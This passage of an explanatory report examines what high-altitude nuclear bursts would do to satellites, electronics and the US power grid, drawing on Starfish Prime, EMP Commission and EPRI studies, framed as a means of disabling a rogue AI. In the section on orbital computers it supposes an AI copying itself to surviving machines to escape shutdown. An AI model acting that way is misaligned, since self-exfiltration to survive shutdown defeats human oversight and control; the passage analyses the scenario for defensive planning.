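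| TRAAC, US research | Solar cells deteriorated; stopped transmitting after 36 days |
| Telstar 1, communications | Launched the day after the explosion; command decoder began to fail within a month, and the whole command system failed in February 1963 |
| Alouette 1, Canadian research | Launched in September 1962; degraded but survived because its builders had overdesigned it |

Engineers traced Telstar's failure to particular transistors and reproduced it in the laboratory, so the evidence in that case is unusually strong. The count of damaged satellites may be too low, because some of the other satellites were secret or Soviet, and their owners had no reason to publish faults.

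War on the Rocks, an online defence magazine, puts the toll at about a third of the satellites then in low orbit, which is close to the official count. It also states that the explosion destroyed satellites in direct view, but the satellites in the table declined gradually over days to months. The astronomer Jonathan McDowell described the damage better when he told Scientific American that the extra radiation dose over months and years was to blame. After the astronaut Walter Schirra orbited the Earth that October, an Air Force spokesman said the leftover radiation would have killed him if he had flown above 640 km.

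### What a similar burst would do now

Far more satellites now fly where the electrons would collect. Snyder and colleagues counted 6,253 working satellites at the start of 2023, including 5,591 in low Earth orbit, below 2,000 km. Most of those were communications satellites, and SpaceX's Starlink was the largest group.

Conrad and colleagues give the example of a single burst at 400 km, whose X-rays would immediately put up to about 20% of low-orbit satellites at risk. A bigger explosion would not reach more of them, because the Earth shields the rest. The 20% figure is based on the X-ray dose at which the most sensitive components start to be in danger, so many of the exposed satellites might survive. Conrad and colleagues thought it fairly unlikely that any particular satellite would be close enough to suffer this kind of damage.

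The trapped electrons are the larger threat. A typical low-orbit satellite is designed to last about five years. Snyder and colleagues estimate that a tenfold rise in electron density would cut that to about six months, and a thousandfold rise in the radiation dose to several days. Thin shielding protects some parts, such as solar cells. On Explorer 14, a satellite launched in October 1962, bare solar cells lost 40% to 70% of their output, while cells under a cover less than a tenth of a millimetre thick lost 10%. But the electronics inside a commercial satellite would need far more protection than its owners now pay for. *High-Altitude Nuclear Explosions*, published by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that generally only military satellites have that protection.

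Nobody can say how many satellites a given burst would disable. The electrons would fill some regions of the magnetic field and miss others, so a single explosion might spare some satellites in low orbit. Conrad and colleagues put the uncertainty in predicting the trapped radiation at one to two orders of magnitude. On Snyder's figures, an error of that size is enough to change whether a constellation lasts for months or fails within days or weeks.

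Operators might have to wait months or even years to replace the lost satellites, because new ones would enter the same radiation. Dead satellites can't steer, which raises the risk of collisions. GPS satellites, and the television and weather satellites in geostationary orbit, fly much higher and would largely escape harm, although the pulse could damage the ground stations that control them.

A government that wanted to spare the satellites could set off the weapon at a lower altitude. Snyder and colleagues found that a burst at 30 km would do satellites little direct harm, though a large one could still leave some trapped electrons. But the pulse from that height would reach only about 600 km along the ground in every direction, compared with 2,200 km from Starfish Prime's altitude.

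### Computers in orbit, and who would lose more

A small amount of AI hardware has already gone into orbit. A Chinese company launched 12 satellites with AI processors in May 2025, and the American startup Starcloud launched one carrying an Nvidia data-centre GPU that November. Nvidia and SpaceX are planning much larger machines, and have redesigned Nvidia's latest AI computing platform for use in space (Jewett, 2026, *Nvidia Debuts Computing Platform for Space, Working With SpaceX*). Each unit, called Kyber Galaxy, holds 72 GPUs, and the first should launch in 2027 (Udinmwen, 2026, *Nvidia and SpaceX want to put 72-GPU Kyber Galaxy in low Earth orbit*). The units will fly on SpaceX's Starmind satellites and perhaps on other companies' spacecraft (Wall, 2026, *The heart of Starmind*). Some experts doubt that orbital data centres make sense (Dent, 2026, *NVIDIA's 'Kyber Galaxy' GPUs are designed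 for Elon Musk's orbiting AI data centers*).

E1 would barely affect data centres in orbit, because it forms in the atmosphere below them and radiates downward. X-rays would hit them first, if the burst was in view, followed by electrons. Their solar panels, which supply all their power, are especially exposed. But the electrons would take days, weeks or months to disable a data centre. Transit 4B, for example, stopped transmitting 24 days after Starfish Prime. An AI running on such a satellite would have time to copy itself to surviving machines elsewhere once the radio interference from the explosion had cleared, which takes minutes to hours.

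For now, the loss of satellites would hurt the defenders more than a rogue AI. Almost all AI computing is on the ground, in data centres linked by fibre-optic cables, so destroying satellites would remove little of the AI's processing power, though it might lose contact with robots or drones in remote places. The defenders would lose much of their satellite internet just when the pulse had disrupted telephone networks on the ground. They would also lose most of the satellites that observe the Earth for disaster relief. The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, points out that US forces also rely on satellites to track missiles and communicate with troops overseas. Countries that had no part in the decision would lose their satellites too.

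The case for using the weapon would be stronger if a large share of the world's AI computing moved into low orbit. Even then, the radiation would also disable the defenders' low-orbit satellites, and it would act slowly enough for the AI to respond.

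## How much modern electronics would fail?

The 1962 tests mostly exposed copper windings and vacuum tubes, so the evidence about microchips comes from laboratories. Most devices that engineers have tested survived the E1 field itself, some at well above 50 kV/m. Surges arriving along cables broke some of them at a few thousand volts or less. Nobody has turned these results into a credible failure rate for a whole country's electronics. The best-known estimate covers only digital protective relays, the devices in substations that detect faults and open circuit breakers. It suggests that E1 would disrupt or damage 5% to 15% of those on transmission lines.

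### Field tests and injection tests

In a field test, engineers place a device inside a large antenna-like structure and send a pulse across it. In an injection test, they connect a pulse generator to one of the device's ports (its sockets and terminals) and send in the kind of surge a long cable would deliver.

A field test exposes every part of the device at once, but few simulators have room for hundreds of metres of cable, so it misses the largest surges. An injection test supplies those surges, but usually to one port at a time, and testers must first calculate their size. The US Defense Nuclear Agency's *High-Altitude Nuclear Electromagnetic Pulse (HEMP) Environment Simulation* (1992) rates field tests of complete systems as the most reliable. The American military has tested whole aircraft and ships this way, but such a test is rarely practical for a substation, and the result would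 hold for only one layout of cables.

Calculation can't replace either test. Savage and colleagues report that engineers have struggled even to predict which part of a system will fail, let alone to estimate the failure level to within a factor of ten.

### Relays, controllers, a PC and a network switch

Metatech, the engineering company Savage and colleagues worked for, ran injection tests in the early 2000s for the EMP Commission, a panel set up by the US Congress. Its engineers injected pulses into running equipment, each rising in 5 nanoseconds and lasting 50. They raised the voltage in steps and checked for upset or damage after each pulse. The pulse generator could produce up to about 8 kV.

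| Device | Upset | Damage |
|---|---|---|
| Two older electromechanical relays | None | None up to 8 kV |
| Digital relay | 3.2 kV into a serial port; needed switching off and on | None up to the generator's limit |
| Industrial controller of a type used on pipelines | 3 kV into the Ethernet (network) port | 1 kV into an analogue output; 4.5 kV into the Ethernet port |
| Small, cheap industrial controller | Several ports; some upsets required reloading the program | Ethernet port at 7 kV; an analogue input also failed |
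| Desktop PC | 4.5–5 kV into the network ports; a restart cured it | 750 volts into a serial port |
| Eight-port network switch | 2–2.5 kV into one port stopped all eight; a restart cured it | None reported |

Whether the PC failed depended almost entirely on which port received the pulse. Its serial ports failed at 750 volts, while pulses to its telephone modem and mains plug caused no trouble. A surge could also damage parts it had not entered directly. When the engineers pulsed the pipeline controller's serial port, a separate input card failed, probably because the current had crossed it on its way back to earth.

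These levels need to be compared with the voltages that real cables would carry. Savage and colleagues calculated those voltages for cables at random places and angles within the exposed region. For a 10-metre control cable lying on the ground, the median was 130 to 350 volts, depending on the burst. For a 100-metre cable, it was 380 to 780 volts. For a vertical cable only 4 metres long, the median was higher, at 1,200 to 4,000 volts, because the reflection from the ground strengthens the vertical part of the field.

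So a typical cable on the ground would not have broken most of the ports in the table. The danger comes from the few cables that would carry much higher voltages, around 10 kV in about 1% of those at ground level and as much as 70 kV in a few vertical ones. The share of that voltage that would reach the electronics at the far end varies enormously from site to site.

Heavy equipment fails at much higher voltages. Idaho National Laboratory's *Strategies, Protections, and Mitigations for the Electric Grid from Electromagnetic Pulse Effects* (2016) describes tests of 19 small distribution transformers, the kind that supply a few houses. About a third failed, those without surge protection at 250 to 300 kV.

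### Digital relays and the argument over them

EPRI ran both kinds of test on digital relays during a three-year study with more than 60 utilities. EPRI (2019) reported that the relays generally withstood the field but were vulnerable to surges on their control and communication cables. According to Horton, who led the work, the field did less harm than the engineers had expected, while injected surges caused failures at lower voltages than expected.

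*Testing Protective Relays and Power Generation Control Systems to HEMP* (Rooney, Bollen and colleagues, 2020), a study for the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, found the same contrast. The engineers exposed three models of digital relay to fields of 74 to 90 kV/m. Two models showed no response. The display froze on one unit of the third model, but a second unit had no trouble. When the engineers injected the currents that a military standard prescribes for cables, up to thousands of amperes, all three models suffered lasting upset or damage.

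These results are consistent because the only cable attached to each relay in the field tests was its battery supply, so the relays never received the surges that long instrument cables would have brought in. Quoting only the field tests makes the relays look almost immune, while quoting only the injection tests implies that every relay would receive the military standard's worst case.

EPRI tried to combine the two kinds of evidence. According to EPRI's *High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Hardening Pilot Projects*, engineers model the surge or field that each device would receive and count the device as affected if that exceeds the level it withstood in the laboratory. EPRI Journal's *New EPRI Research Outlines Possible Impacts and How to Protect Against Them* reports that a moderate E1 would disrupt or damage about 5% of the relays at the ends of transmission lines, and a severe one about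 15%. The two cases correspond to peak fields of 25 and 50 kV/m. Both percentages combine disruption with damage, so they don't show how many relays would need replacing.

The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force's *Technical Review of Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) Report* (2019) argued that these figures were too low. The task force, a group of more than 360 people from the military, government, laboratories and industry, pointed out that upsets and some damage had occurred at 3 to 5 kV in the EMP Commission's tests, whereas EPRI's relays malfunctioned at 15 to 80 kV. EPRI had not disclosed which makes and models it tested, or worked out how common each was on the grid. The task force also noted that communications equipment in substations tends to be more sensitive than the relays.

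The secrecy about models is a serious weakness, because nobody outside EPRI can check whether it happened to choose sturdy ones. But the gap in voltages may be smaller than it looks. In the results Savage and colleagues published, fast pulses caused only one fault in the digital relay, an upset through a serial port. The damage between 3 and 5 kV was to the pipeline controller. A serial port is also more delicate than the terminals that receive a relay's instrument cables. And "level" can mean either the voltage set on the generator or the lower voltage that appears at the port once current flows. In one of Metatech's examples, these were 5.5 kV and 3.2 kV. Without EPRI's full test records, nobody can tell how much of the gap these differences explain.

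E1 seems unlikely to make an undamaged relay open its circuit breaker by mistake. Rooney and colleagues sent one relay a pulse of current nearly three times its trip setting, and the relay did not trip until they lengthened the pulse to about 4 milliseconds, which is thousands of times longer than E1.

### Cars and trucks

The EMP Commission's report on critical infrastructure, published in 2008, describes field tests of 37 cars built between 1986 and 2002, and 18 trucks. The simulator could produce about 50 kV/m. None of the vehicles suffered any effect while switched off. With their engines running, they responded as follows:

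| Worst effect | Cars | Trucks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8 | 5 |
| Minor, such as blinking dashboard lights | 25 | 10 |
| Dashboard electronics damaged | 1 | 0 |
| Engine stopped, then restarted | 3 | 2 |
| Engine stopped, vehicle towed for repair | 0 | 1 |

The three cars stopped at about 30 kV/m or more. A field test suits vehicles well because all of a car's wiring fits inside the simulator. The results contradict the popular idea that every car would fail at once. Savage and colleagues also expected some vehicles to fail, but noted that short cabling limits the risk.

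Many of the 25 cars with minor faults may never have faced the full 50 kV/m, because the engineers stopped testing a car as soon as it showed any abnormal response. One truck in 18 is about 6%, but with so small a sample, the true rate for similar trucks could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 27%. The cars are also now more than 20 years old. A modern electric car contains far more electronics, and one plugged in to charge would also face surges from the mains.

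### Why the same device can survive one pulse and fail another

Whether a device fails can depend on whether it is switched on, because a small surge can start a failure that the device's own power supply then completes, as happened in Honolulu's streetlights. Savage and colleagues therefore recommend testing equipment while it is running. They also recommend repeating the pulse, because the result can depend on what the device is doing when the pulse arrives. Switching equipment off before a pulse reduces the risk, and unplugging its long cables reduces it further.

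Cable length affects how long the surge lasts as well as its voltage. A component fails when it heats up faster than the heat can escape, so a longer pulse can ruin it at a lower voltage. Metatech's digital relay survived every fast pulse, but one of its timing ports failed under a 50-microsecond pulse with the generator set to 600 volts. That figure is a poor guide to E1, because an E1 pulse that strikes a 100-metre cable side-on produces a surge lasting about a third of a microsecond, the time light takes to travel the cable's length.

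Built-in protection is uneven. Substation equipment already has to survive strong surges from everyday switching, according to In Compliance Magazine's *Protection of High Voltage Power Substation Control Electronics from HEMP and IEMI*. Metatech's digital relay had protective components on most of its ports, while the two controllers, which were much cheaper, had little protection.

Computers and telephones have some protection against static electricity, because a person who has walked across a carpet can discharge thousands of volts into a port. A standard laboratory test imitates this by charging a 150-picofarad capacitor to 8,000 volts, which stores

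$$\tfrac{1}{2}CV^2 = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 150\times10^{-12} \times 8000^2 \approx 0.005 \text{ joules}$$

The discharge rises in about a nanosecond, faster than E1, so a port that survives it has a good chance of surviving the surge from a short wire. A long cable can deliver more energy. A 4,000-volt surge lasting a third of a microsecond on an overhead wire carries about 0.013 joules, nearly three times as much as the discharge, and a surge of ten times that voltage carries a hundred times the energy.

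Protection against lightning does not necessarily protect against HEMP. In *Early-Time (E1) High-Altitude Electromagnetic Pulse Effects on Transient Voltage Surge Suppressors*, Llanes, Halligan and colleagues tested the suppressors that protect equipment in substations. They found that the suppressors coped with pulses lasting microseconds, as lightning's do, but did not protect against pulses lasting tens of nanoseconds, and concluded that nobody should rely on these devices against HEMP.

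One likely reason is the wire that connects a suppressor to earth. Any wire resists a sudden change in current, and the voltage across it is

$$V = L\,\frac{\Delta I}{\Delta t}$$

where $L$ is its inductance, roughly 0.3 microhenries for 30 cm of wire. If the current rises by 100 amperes in a microsecond, the wire adds only 30 volts. If it rises by the same amount in 5 nanoseconds, the wire adds 6,000 volts, and the equipment receives that voltage even if the suppressor works perfectly. Savage and colleagues found earth wires of about this length in a substation and warned that much of E1 would continue past them into the building.

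Surge protection designed for faster pulses can work. Rooney and colleagues fitted surge-absorbing components and spark gaps at the bottom of an equipment rack, with the electronics at the top. Two of the three relay models then survived the largest currents in the test. The third still failed, but only at more than five times the current that had damaged it without the protection. A power-plant controller also needed this protection, because without it the controller was vulnerable to currents between a tenth and a third of the military level.

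### From one device to a failure probability

A study of a whole region has to estimate failures among many thousands of devices that nobody has tested. Das, Guttromson and Catanach (2024), in *Development of Bayesian Component Failure Models in E1 HEMP Grid Analysis*, describe how Sandia National Laboratories does this. Each type of component gets a curve showing the probability that it will fail at or below a given voltage:

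$$P_{\text{fail}}(V) = \int_0^V p(v)\,dv$$

Here $p(v)$ describes how failure voltages are distributed among components of that type. A simulation calculates the voltage reaching each component, uses the curve to find the probability of failure at that voltage, and then randomly determines whether the component fails, using that probability. If the curve gives 5%, about one in 20 such components will fail in each run.

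Testing a single device can't produce a curve of failure probability against voltage. A naive model would predict that every similar device fails at 40 kV if the test device did, and that none fail if it survived. Other brands may differ, wiring in the field may not match the laboratory's, and the real pulse may have a different shape. Repeated shots also weaken the test device, so it may fail at a lower voltage than a fresh one would.

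Das and colleagues therefore use a Bayesian method, starting with an expert's estimate and revising it as results come in. They can also use results from similar brands and models, and allow for the damage done by earlier shots. Their example is the trip coil, a small electromagnet that opens a circuit breaker. The expert guessed that 1% would fail at or below 25 kV and 95% at or below 175 kV. On a bell curve fitted to those two points, half the coils fail by about 113 kV and only about 19% by 80 kV. Sandia then tested 12 identical coils at 20 to 80 kV, raising the voltage until each one failed, and found them far more vulnerable than the expert had estimated.

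When tests are scarce, the estimated chance of failure depends heavily on the choice of expert. Elsewhere in the paper, Das and colleagues use an estimate of 1% failing by 30 kV and 99% by 60 kV. A bell curve through those points gives a 78% chance of failure at 50 kV, while the estimate they used for the trip coils gives 5%. A dozen tests can correct a bad guess, but many components have been tested only once or twice.

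The number of failures also depends on how failure is defined. The engineers counted a coil as failed when its insulation broke down, but every coil still worked mechanically afterwards. A simulation that assumes each failed coil leaves a breaker unable to open would overstate the immediate harm, though the damaged insulation might cause trouble later.

### What the tests cannot settle

Idaho National Laboratory concluded in 2016 that there were "more unknowns than knowns". Many of the older tests used equipment that was not powered up, and few covered modern control or wireless technology. Tests in the late 1980s found failures or serious upsets in most of the consumer electronics examined, including computers and mobile phones, but did not record the levels at which they occurred. These results are little help in predicting how a phone or laptop made today would fare. Smaller transistors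 take less energy to ruin, but shorter wiring and better protection make devices less vulnerable. Savage and colleagues thought it unlikely that all electronics would stop working, even in a small region, and expected very small devices such as wristwatches to have little trouble.

Testers can also miss damage. As the pulses grew stronger, one output card in Metatech's pipeline controller became less and less accurate before it stopped working. A sensor that gives slightly wrong readings, or a safety program with a corrupted instruction, might pass a quick check and cause an accident weeks later.

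Even perfect data on single devices would not settle what happens to a system that depends on many of them. If a system needs all of its $n$ devices, and each fails independently with probability $p$, its chance of surviving is

$$P_{\text{survive}} = (1-p)^n$$

If a system needs all 100 of its devices, and each has an independent 1% chance of failing in a pulse, the chance that the system keeps working is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. It would probably stop even though 99% of its devices were expected to survive. No modern network or vehicle fleet has been exposed to a real pulse, so nobody knows how many systems are this fragile.

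Spares improve the odds, but by less than they would if devices failed independently. In that case, two devices that each have a 5% chance of failing would both fail 0.25% of the time. But if they are the same model, sit in the same rack and share a cable, a surge that breaks one will probably break the other, and the chance of losing both could be close to 5%.

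## Would the power grid go down, and for how long?

A single nuclear burst high above the United States could black out several states. The EMP Commission and EPRI, which have studied the question most, agree on this but disagree about how long the power would stay off. The Commission thought the blackout might last for months, and in some places for more than a year. EPRI expects recovery to take about as long as after other large blackouts, but only if utilities have already protected their equipment against E1.

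### The case for a blackout lasting months

The *Report of the Commission to Assess the Threat to the United States* (2004), from the EMP Commission that Congress created, warned that one attack might instantly degrade at least 70% of the country's electrical service. Recovery would take months to years, instead of days to weeks.

The 70% figure reflects the layout of the American grid, which consists of three networks, the Eastern, Western and Texas interconnections. The links between them normally stop a disturbance in one from spreading to the others. The Eastern Interconnection serves about 70% of the country's people and electrical demand. In the Commission's illustration of a single burst, the exposed area also contained about 70% of demand. The figure therefore assumes that the whole exposed area, or the whole Eastern Interconnection, would fail together.

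The EMP Commission's *Critical National Infrastructures* (2008) gives the full argument. An ordinary blackout starts with one or two faults. The one that hit the north-eastern United States in August 2003 began with a single power line and took several hours to spread. A pulse would cause hundreds or thousands of faults at once, in roughly this order:

1. E1 makes sparks jump across the insulators on neighbourhood power lines, which cuts off many customers in the same instant. The Commission thought that suddenly losing 1% of demand could bring a network down, and that losing more than 10% very probably would.
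2. E1 also upsets or damages the electronics that operators use to monitor and control the grid, including some of the protective relays.
3. E3 drives current through the large transformers. Where a relay has failed, nothing disconnects the transformer before this current, or the surges from the collapsing grid, can damage it.
4. Utilities cannot replace the transformers quickly. In 2008 the United States had about 2,000 rated at 345 kV or more, many of them custom-built. The world's factories made fewer than 100 a year, and a new order took nearly three years to arrive.

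On those figures, replacing 200 transformers would take more than two years of the world's output. The Commission said nobody could predict the recovery time precisely, but estimated that restoring even reduced service could well take many weeks, with some chance of months, and perhaps more than a year in some places.

The third step is the weakest. It depends on relays failing in large numbers, but relays were the most robust electronic devices the Commission tested. However, the same report also says the relay tests gave "cause for serious concern". The Commission also had no model of the whole sequence. NERC, the body responsible for the reliability of the North American grid, told it that no existing model could confidently predict the outcome of so many failures at once. The Commission therefore based its conclusion about a months-long blackout on expert judgement rather than calculation,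 which was reasonable in the circumstances.

The EMP Commission's *Assessing the Threat from Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP)* (2017) went further, saying that a nationwide blackout could plausibly last a year or longer. Its footnote for this claim cites Conrad and colleagues' study of satellite damage, which is not evidence about how long a grid takes to restart. The Commission had little time for new work because it first met in January 2017 and its mandate ran out that June. Its main technical contribution was a higher estimate of the peak E3 field, 85 V/km, derived from measurements of two Soviet tests in 1962.

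### What happened in Quebec

The closest thing to a real test of E3 on a modern grid came on 13 March 1989, when a solar storm drove currents through power lines in North America and Britain. In Quebec the currents distorted the normal alternating voltage, and seven devices that held the voltage steady shut down automatically. The rest of Quebec's grid went down in less than 90 seconds. About six million people lost power for several hours, and a million still had none nine hours later. The storm also ruined a large transformer at the Salem nuclear plant in New Jersey and damaged two in southern England. Salem had access to a replacement, without which it would have stayed shut for about a year.

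The 1989 solar storm collapsed Quebec's grid in under two minutes, and most of the grid recovered the same day. But Quebec's engineers still had working telephones and control systems, because a solar storm produces no E1. The E3 from a nuclear burst could also be considerably stronger than the 1989 storm, although it would last minutes rather than hours.

### How E3 pulls down the voltage

Direct current magnetises a transformer's iron core in one direction. The core then saturates, meaning it can hold no more magnetism, during part of each alternating cycle. While it is saturated, the transformer draws a large extra current. This heats the transformer, distorts the voltage and increases the demand for reactive power. Reactive power flows back and forth between generators and the magnetic fields in motors and transformers. It does no useful work, but without enough of it the grid's voltage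 falls.

EPRI's *Magnetohydrodynamic Electromagnetic Pulse Assessment of the Continental U.S. Electric Grid* (2017) used a simple rule for this extra demand. For the largest transformers at normal voltage, the rule amounts to

$$Q \approx 2.2\,V I$$

where $Q$ is the reactive power, $V$ is the transformer's rated voltage and $I$ is the direct current in each phase of its winding. If 200 amperes flow through a 500 kV transformer, it draws

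$$2.2 \times 500{,}000 \times 200 = 220 \text{ million volt-amperes}$$

That is roughly what one large generator can supply, and E3 would saturate transformers across a wide region at the same time.

In a voltage collapse, falling voltage makes air conditioners and other motors slow down or stall and draw more current, which lowers the voltage further. Generators can make up some of the shortfall, but their protection systems soon limit how much. If the voltage or frequency strays too far from normal, generators disconnect, which puts more load on the rest.

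EPRI simulated how the grid would respond to a single burst over each of 11 notional locations in the United States, at summer peak demand. The E3 field reached 24 V/km. Each run covered 112 seconds, including the main peak at 60 seconds.

| Result | Locations | Likely extent |
|---|---|---|
| Voltage collapse | 5 | Several states or more, but less than the whole Eastern or Western Interconnection |
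| Local collapse possible | 2 | One state or less |
| No collapse found | 4 | Large losses of generation and demand over a wide area |

None of the simulated bursts brought down the whole country's grid, but where collapse occurred, it was fast. In one run, power stations producing more than 81,000 megawatts had disconnected after about eight seconds, when the calculation could no longer find a workable state for the grid. In another, the grid had lost about 60,000 megawatts of demand after a minute, nearly 7% of the total across the three interconnections. EPRI concluded that operators would not have time to prevent a collapse by hand.

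The effects could be worse than these results suggest, because EPRI left out damage from E1 and the voltage distortion that shut down Quebec's equipment in 1989. At the four locations where the grid survived, it still had too little generation to meet demand when the simulation ended. Automatic controls would have had to correct the shortfall, and E1 might have disabled them. On the other hand, EPRI modelled a time of heavy demand, and a burst on a mild spring night might have less effect.

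Given these results, a government hoping to cut off an AI's electricity could not count on one burst to bring down the grid below. The chance that a burst would cause a regional blackout is not necessarily 5 in 11, however, because the locations were not a random sample.

### How many transformers would overheat?

EPRI had studied transformers first. EPRI's Horton told EPRI Journal (2017) that fears about E3 were based on the belief that it would destroy many transformers. According to the article, past research had not accurately accounted for both the size and the duration of the currents.

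Duration matters because metal takes time to heat up. Under a steady current, the temperature rise after time $t$ is roughly

$$\Delta T(t) = \Delta T_{\text{final}}\left(1 - e^{-t/\tau}\right)$$

where $\Delta T_{\text{final}}$ is the rise the current would eventually cause and $\tau$ is a measure of how slowly the part warms. Suppose $\tau$ is five minutes and the current lasts one minute. The part then reaches only about 18% of its final temperature rise. A weaker current from a solar storm could do more damage if it lasted for hours.

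EPRI (2017) estimated that a single burst would put 3 to 14 transformers at risk of heat damage, depending on where the burst occurred. In 2022 EPRI repeated the work with 89 models of how transformers heat up instead of five. For each transformer, it used the highest temperature any model produced. At the worst location, the E3 field supplied by Los Alamos, which peaked at 35 V/km, put 49 transformers at risk. The Department of Energy's field put only 8 at risk despite its higher peak of 50 V/km, because it covered a much smaller area. One transformer design accounted for most of the increase since EPRI's earlier studies.

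A transformer counted as "at risk" if its calculated temperature exceeded a recommended limit, so it would not necessarily fail. EPRI also assumed that the grid would stay up throughout the pulse, which is the worst case for heating. A transformer without its alternating supply no longer saturates in the same way, so if the grid collapsed in the first few seconds, its transformers would avoid much of the heating.

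Even 49 transformers would be at most about 2.5% of the 2,000 large ones that the Commission counted in 2008. These studies are good evidence that E3 from one burst would not destroy hundreds of transformers by overheating them. They provide less evidence about the Commission's other worry, that surges from the collapsing grid would wreck transformers whose relays had already failed. In 2017 the Commission recommended that engineers test large transformers until they failed, which would help check both sides' models.

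### The 2019 report and its critics

In April 2019 EPRI published a study of E1 and E3 together. It again found that a burst could cause a regional blackout but not a national one, and that damage to large transformers would be minimal, according to Power Magazine's *EMP Threat Real but Limited, EPRI Says in Much-Anticipated Report*. E1 alone did not seem to cause an immediate blackout of a whole interconnection. EPRI called that finding inconclusive because it didn't know how damaged relays would behave or how damage to generator controls would affect the grid later.

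EPRI also expected recovery times to resemble those of other large blackouts, provided that utilities had installed protection against E1, which they had not yet done across the grid. EEI's *EPRI EMP Report & Grid Security*, a briefing from the trade association of investor-owned utilities, says that EPRI and several companies were only starting to try out the protection, at 12 to 14 substations. It also puts the number of large transformers at risk at 3 to 21.

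George Baker, a director of the Foundation for Resilient Societies, which campaigns for better protection, had warned that utilities were reluctant to pay for it because they feared future regulations might make early work obsolete. That February, he told a Senate committee that power stations had a further reason to hold back, since they lacked the transmission companies' right to recover the cost from customers.

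The Electromagnetic Defense Task Force objected to how EPRI chose and tested its relays, and also argued that EPRI had assumed too weak an E3 field. It said EPRI had ignored the 85 V/km that the Commission derived from the Soviet tests, which is about three and a half times the peak in EPRI's voltage study. Current rises in proportion to the field, and so does the demand for reactive power. If the stronger field covered the same area in the same pattern, voltage would probably collapse at more than five of the 11 locations.

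EPRI's 2022 study partly answers this objection. It modeled a 50 V/km field using the Commission's own ground pattern and still found only 8 transformers at risk. But the study covered heating, not voltage collapse, and did not consider fields as strong as 85 V/km. EPRI's original 24 V/km was close to the 25 V/km that the Department of Energy gives for existing threats, so it was a reasonable field for estimating what a present-day weapon might do, though an engineer designing protection to last for decades has good reason to assume a stronger one.

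EPRI's members take in about 90% of US electric utility revenue and would have to pay for much of the protection, which is a reason to check its work carefully. But EPRI published the assumptions behind its voltage model in far more detail than the Commission did for its estimates of recovery times.

Horton told EPRI Journal that the results should be read with caution because the work covered only the transmission system, the high-voltage lines and substations that carry power over long distances, whereas a real pulse "would hit everything". Preliminary EPRI work has since found that E1 could cause widespread damage or disruption in the distribution system, which takes power from substations to homes and businesses. This supports the first step of the Commission's argument, that many customers would drop off the grid at once.

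In EPRI's simulations, the grid survived at four of the 11 locations. Some campaigners still overstate the grid's vulnerability. Secure the Grid's *Speed to Power on a Firm Foundation* (2025) describes the American grid as "completely vulnerable" to the currents that solar storms and E3 produce.

### What would turn days into months

Most large power stations need outside electricity to run their pumps, fans and fuel systems before they can start. After an ordinary blackout, this electricity comes from neighbouring areas that still have power, and engineers restore the grid from the edge of the blackout inwards. According to the Commission, earlier large blackouts in the United States had usually ended within one to several days.

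If neighbouring grids have also lost power, engineers need a "black start" from stations that can start without outside power, mostly hydroelectric plants, small gas or oil units and diesel generators. They connect one of these to a matching amount of demand, then add more generation and demand in small steps. If a step upsets the frequency too much, everything disconnects and they have to begin again. The Commission thought restoring power inward from the edges of a very large blackout would take weeks to months at best.

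Damaged relays would slow every stage. Suppose the route from a black-start station to a large power plant crosses five lines, with one relay at each end of each line. If E1 affects 5% or 15% of relays, as EPRI estimated, and they fail independently, the chance that all ten still work is

$$0.95^{10} \approx 60\% \qquad \text{or} \qquad 0.85^{10} \approx 20\%$$

Many substations have backup relays, and engineers could often choose another route, so the real odds may be better. Some relays would need only a reset. But most substations have no staff, and somebody might have to drive to each one, find the fault and fix it without a reliable telephone.

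The engineers would also have to restore power before backup supplies ran out. Backup batteries often last only a few hours, and emergency generators generally have fuel for less than 72. Gas-fired power stations burn gas as it arrives and keep little on site, while coal stations may have enough fuel for a week to a month. The engineers would need telephones to coordinate repairs, and telephone networks need electricity. If the first repairs take five days instead of two, telephone exchanges and substations may lose their backup power, making the remaining work much harder. A blackout could therefore last for weeks even if every large transformer survived. This is a more convincing explanation for a long blackout than the mass destruction of transformers.

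The Commission compared a small EMP attack to Hurricane Katrina in 2005, after which parts of the Gulf Coast had no electricity for weeks and a few places had none for months. Katrina flooded substations and tore down poles and wires, whereas a pulse would leave most of the poles and wires standing. But Katrina's damage was visible, and crews could drive in from states where everything still worked.

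Losing a few transformers need not prolong the blackout much if engineers can route power around them or find spares. Without a spare, replacing even one takes months, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Electric Utility Infrastructure Vulnerabilities*. Utilities have several schemes for sharing spares, but the National Academies warned that a large attack could overwhelm them. The shortage has also worsened since EPRI began its studies. By the mid-2020s, utilities were commonly waiting two years or more for a large transformer, because new power stations and data centres needed them too. At the production rate the Commission gave in 2008, replacing 49 would take about half a year of the world's output.

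The evidence best supports a blackout across several states lasting days to a few weeks, with longer outages in some places, after one burst over today's mostly unprotected grid. It does not support a year-long nationwide blackout. But the upper end is very uncertain because no study has modelled restarting a grid with E1 damage everywhere at once.

### Newer models, and more than one burst

EPRI acknowledged in 2017 that no commercially available software could model E1, E2 and E3 together across a whole interconnection. The national laboratories have been working on parts of the problem. Sandia, for example, has produced failure curves for individual components.

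Another is a project at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, mainly about solar storms but also covering E3. McDermott, Bretas and colleagues (2022) explained in *Industry Requirements for Geomagnetic Disturbance Models* that engineers were using separate programs to calculate the currents, voltage distortion and transformer heating. The team planned to join these programs and check them against measurements from real transformers.

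They also planned to study whether the distortion changes the predictions of voltage collapse, which could show how much EPRI missed by leaving it out. Another task was to fix a fault in the standard software, which sometimes returns a solution at which no real grid could operate. The project may improve EPRI's methods, but it is not an independent check on them because EPRI is a partner.

A worldwide attack on AI hardware might take dozens of bursts, and none of these studies covers an attack that large. The Commission wrote about attacks with one or a few weapons. EPRI simulated only single bursts over an undamaged grid, and warned readers not to combine the results for different locations.

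Multiplying 49 transformers by 30 would not give a valid estimate of the damage from 30 bursts, because the effects of the bursts would interact. Where the fields of two bursts overlap, the currents they drive may reinforce or cancel each other, depending on their directions. A second burst minutes later would strike a grid that had already lost lines and power stations. Transformers might still be hot from the first burst, or they might be disconnected and therefore safer from overheating. Electronics that survived one E1 pulse might be weaker when the next arrived.

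The biggest difference between one burst and many would be in the recovery. After one burst over the eastern states, Texas and the West could send crews and spare equipment. If every region were hit, none would have much to spare, and the Commission's estimates of months or longer would become more plausible. The United States also imports many of its large transformers, so bursts over Europe and Asia could stop the factories that make replacements.

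## What would it cost the people who depend on the same electronics?

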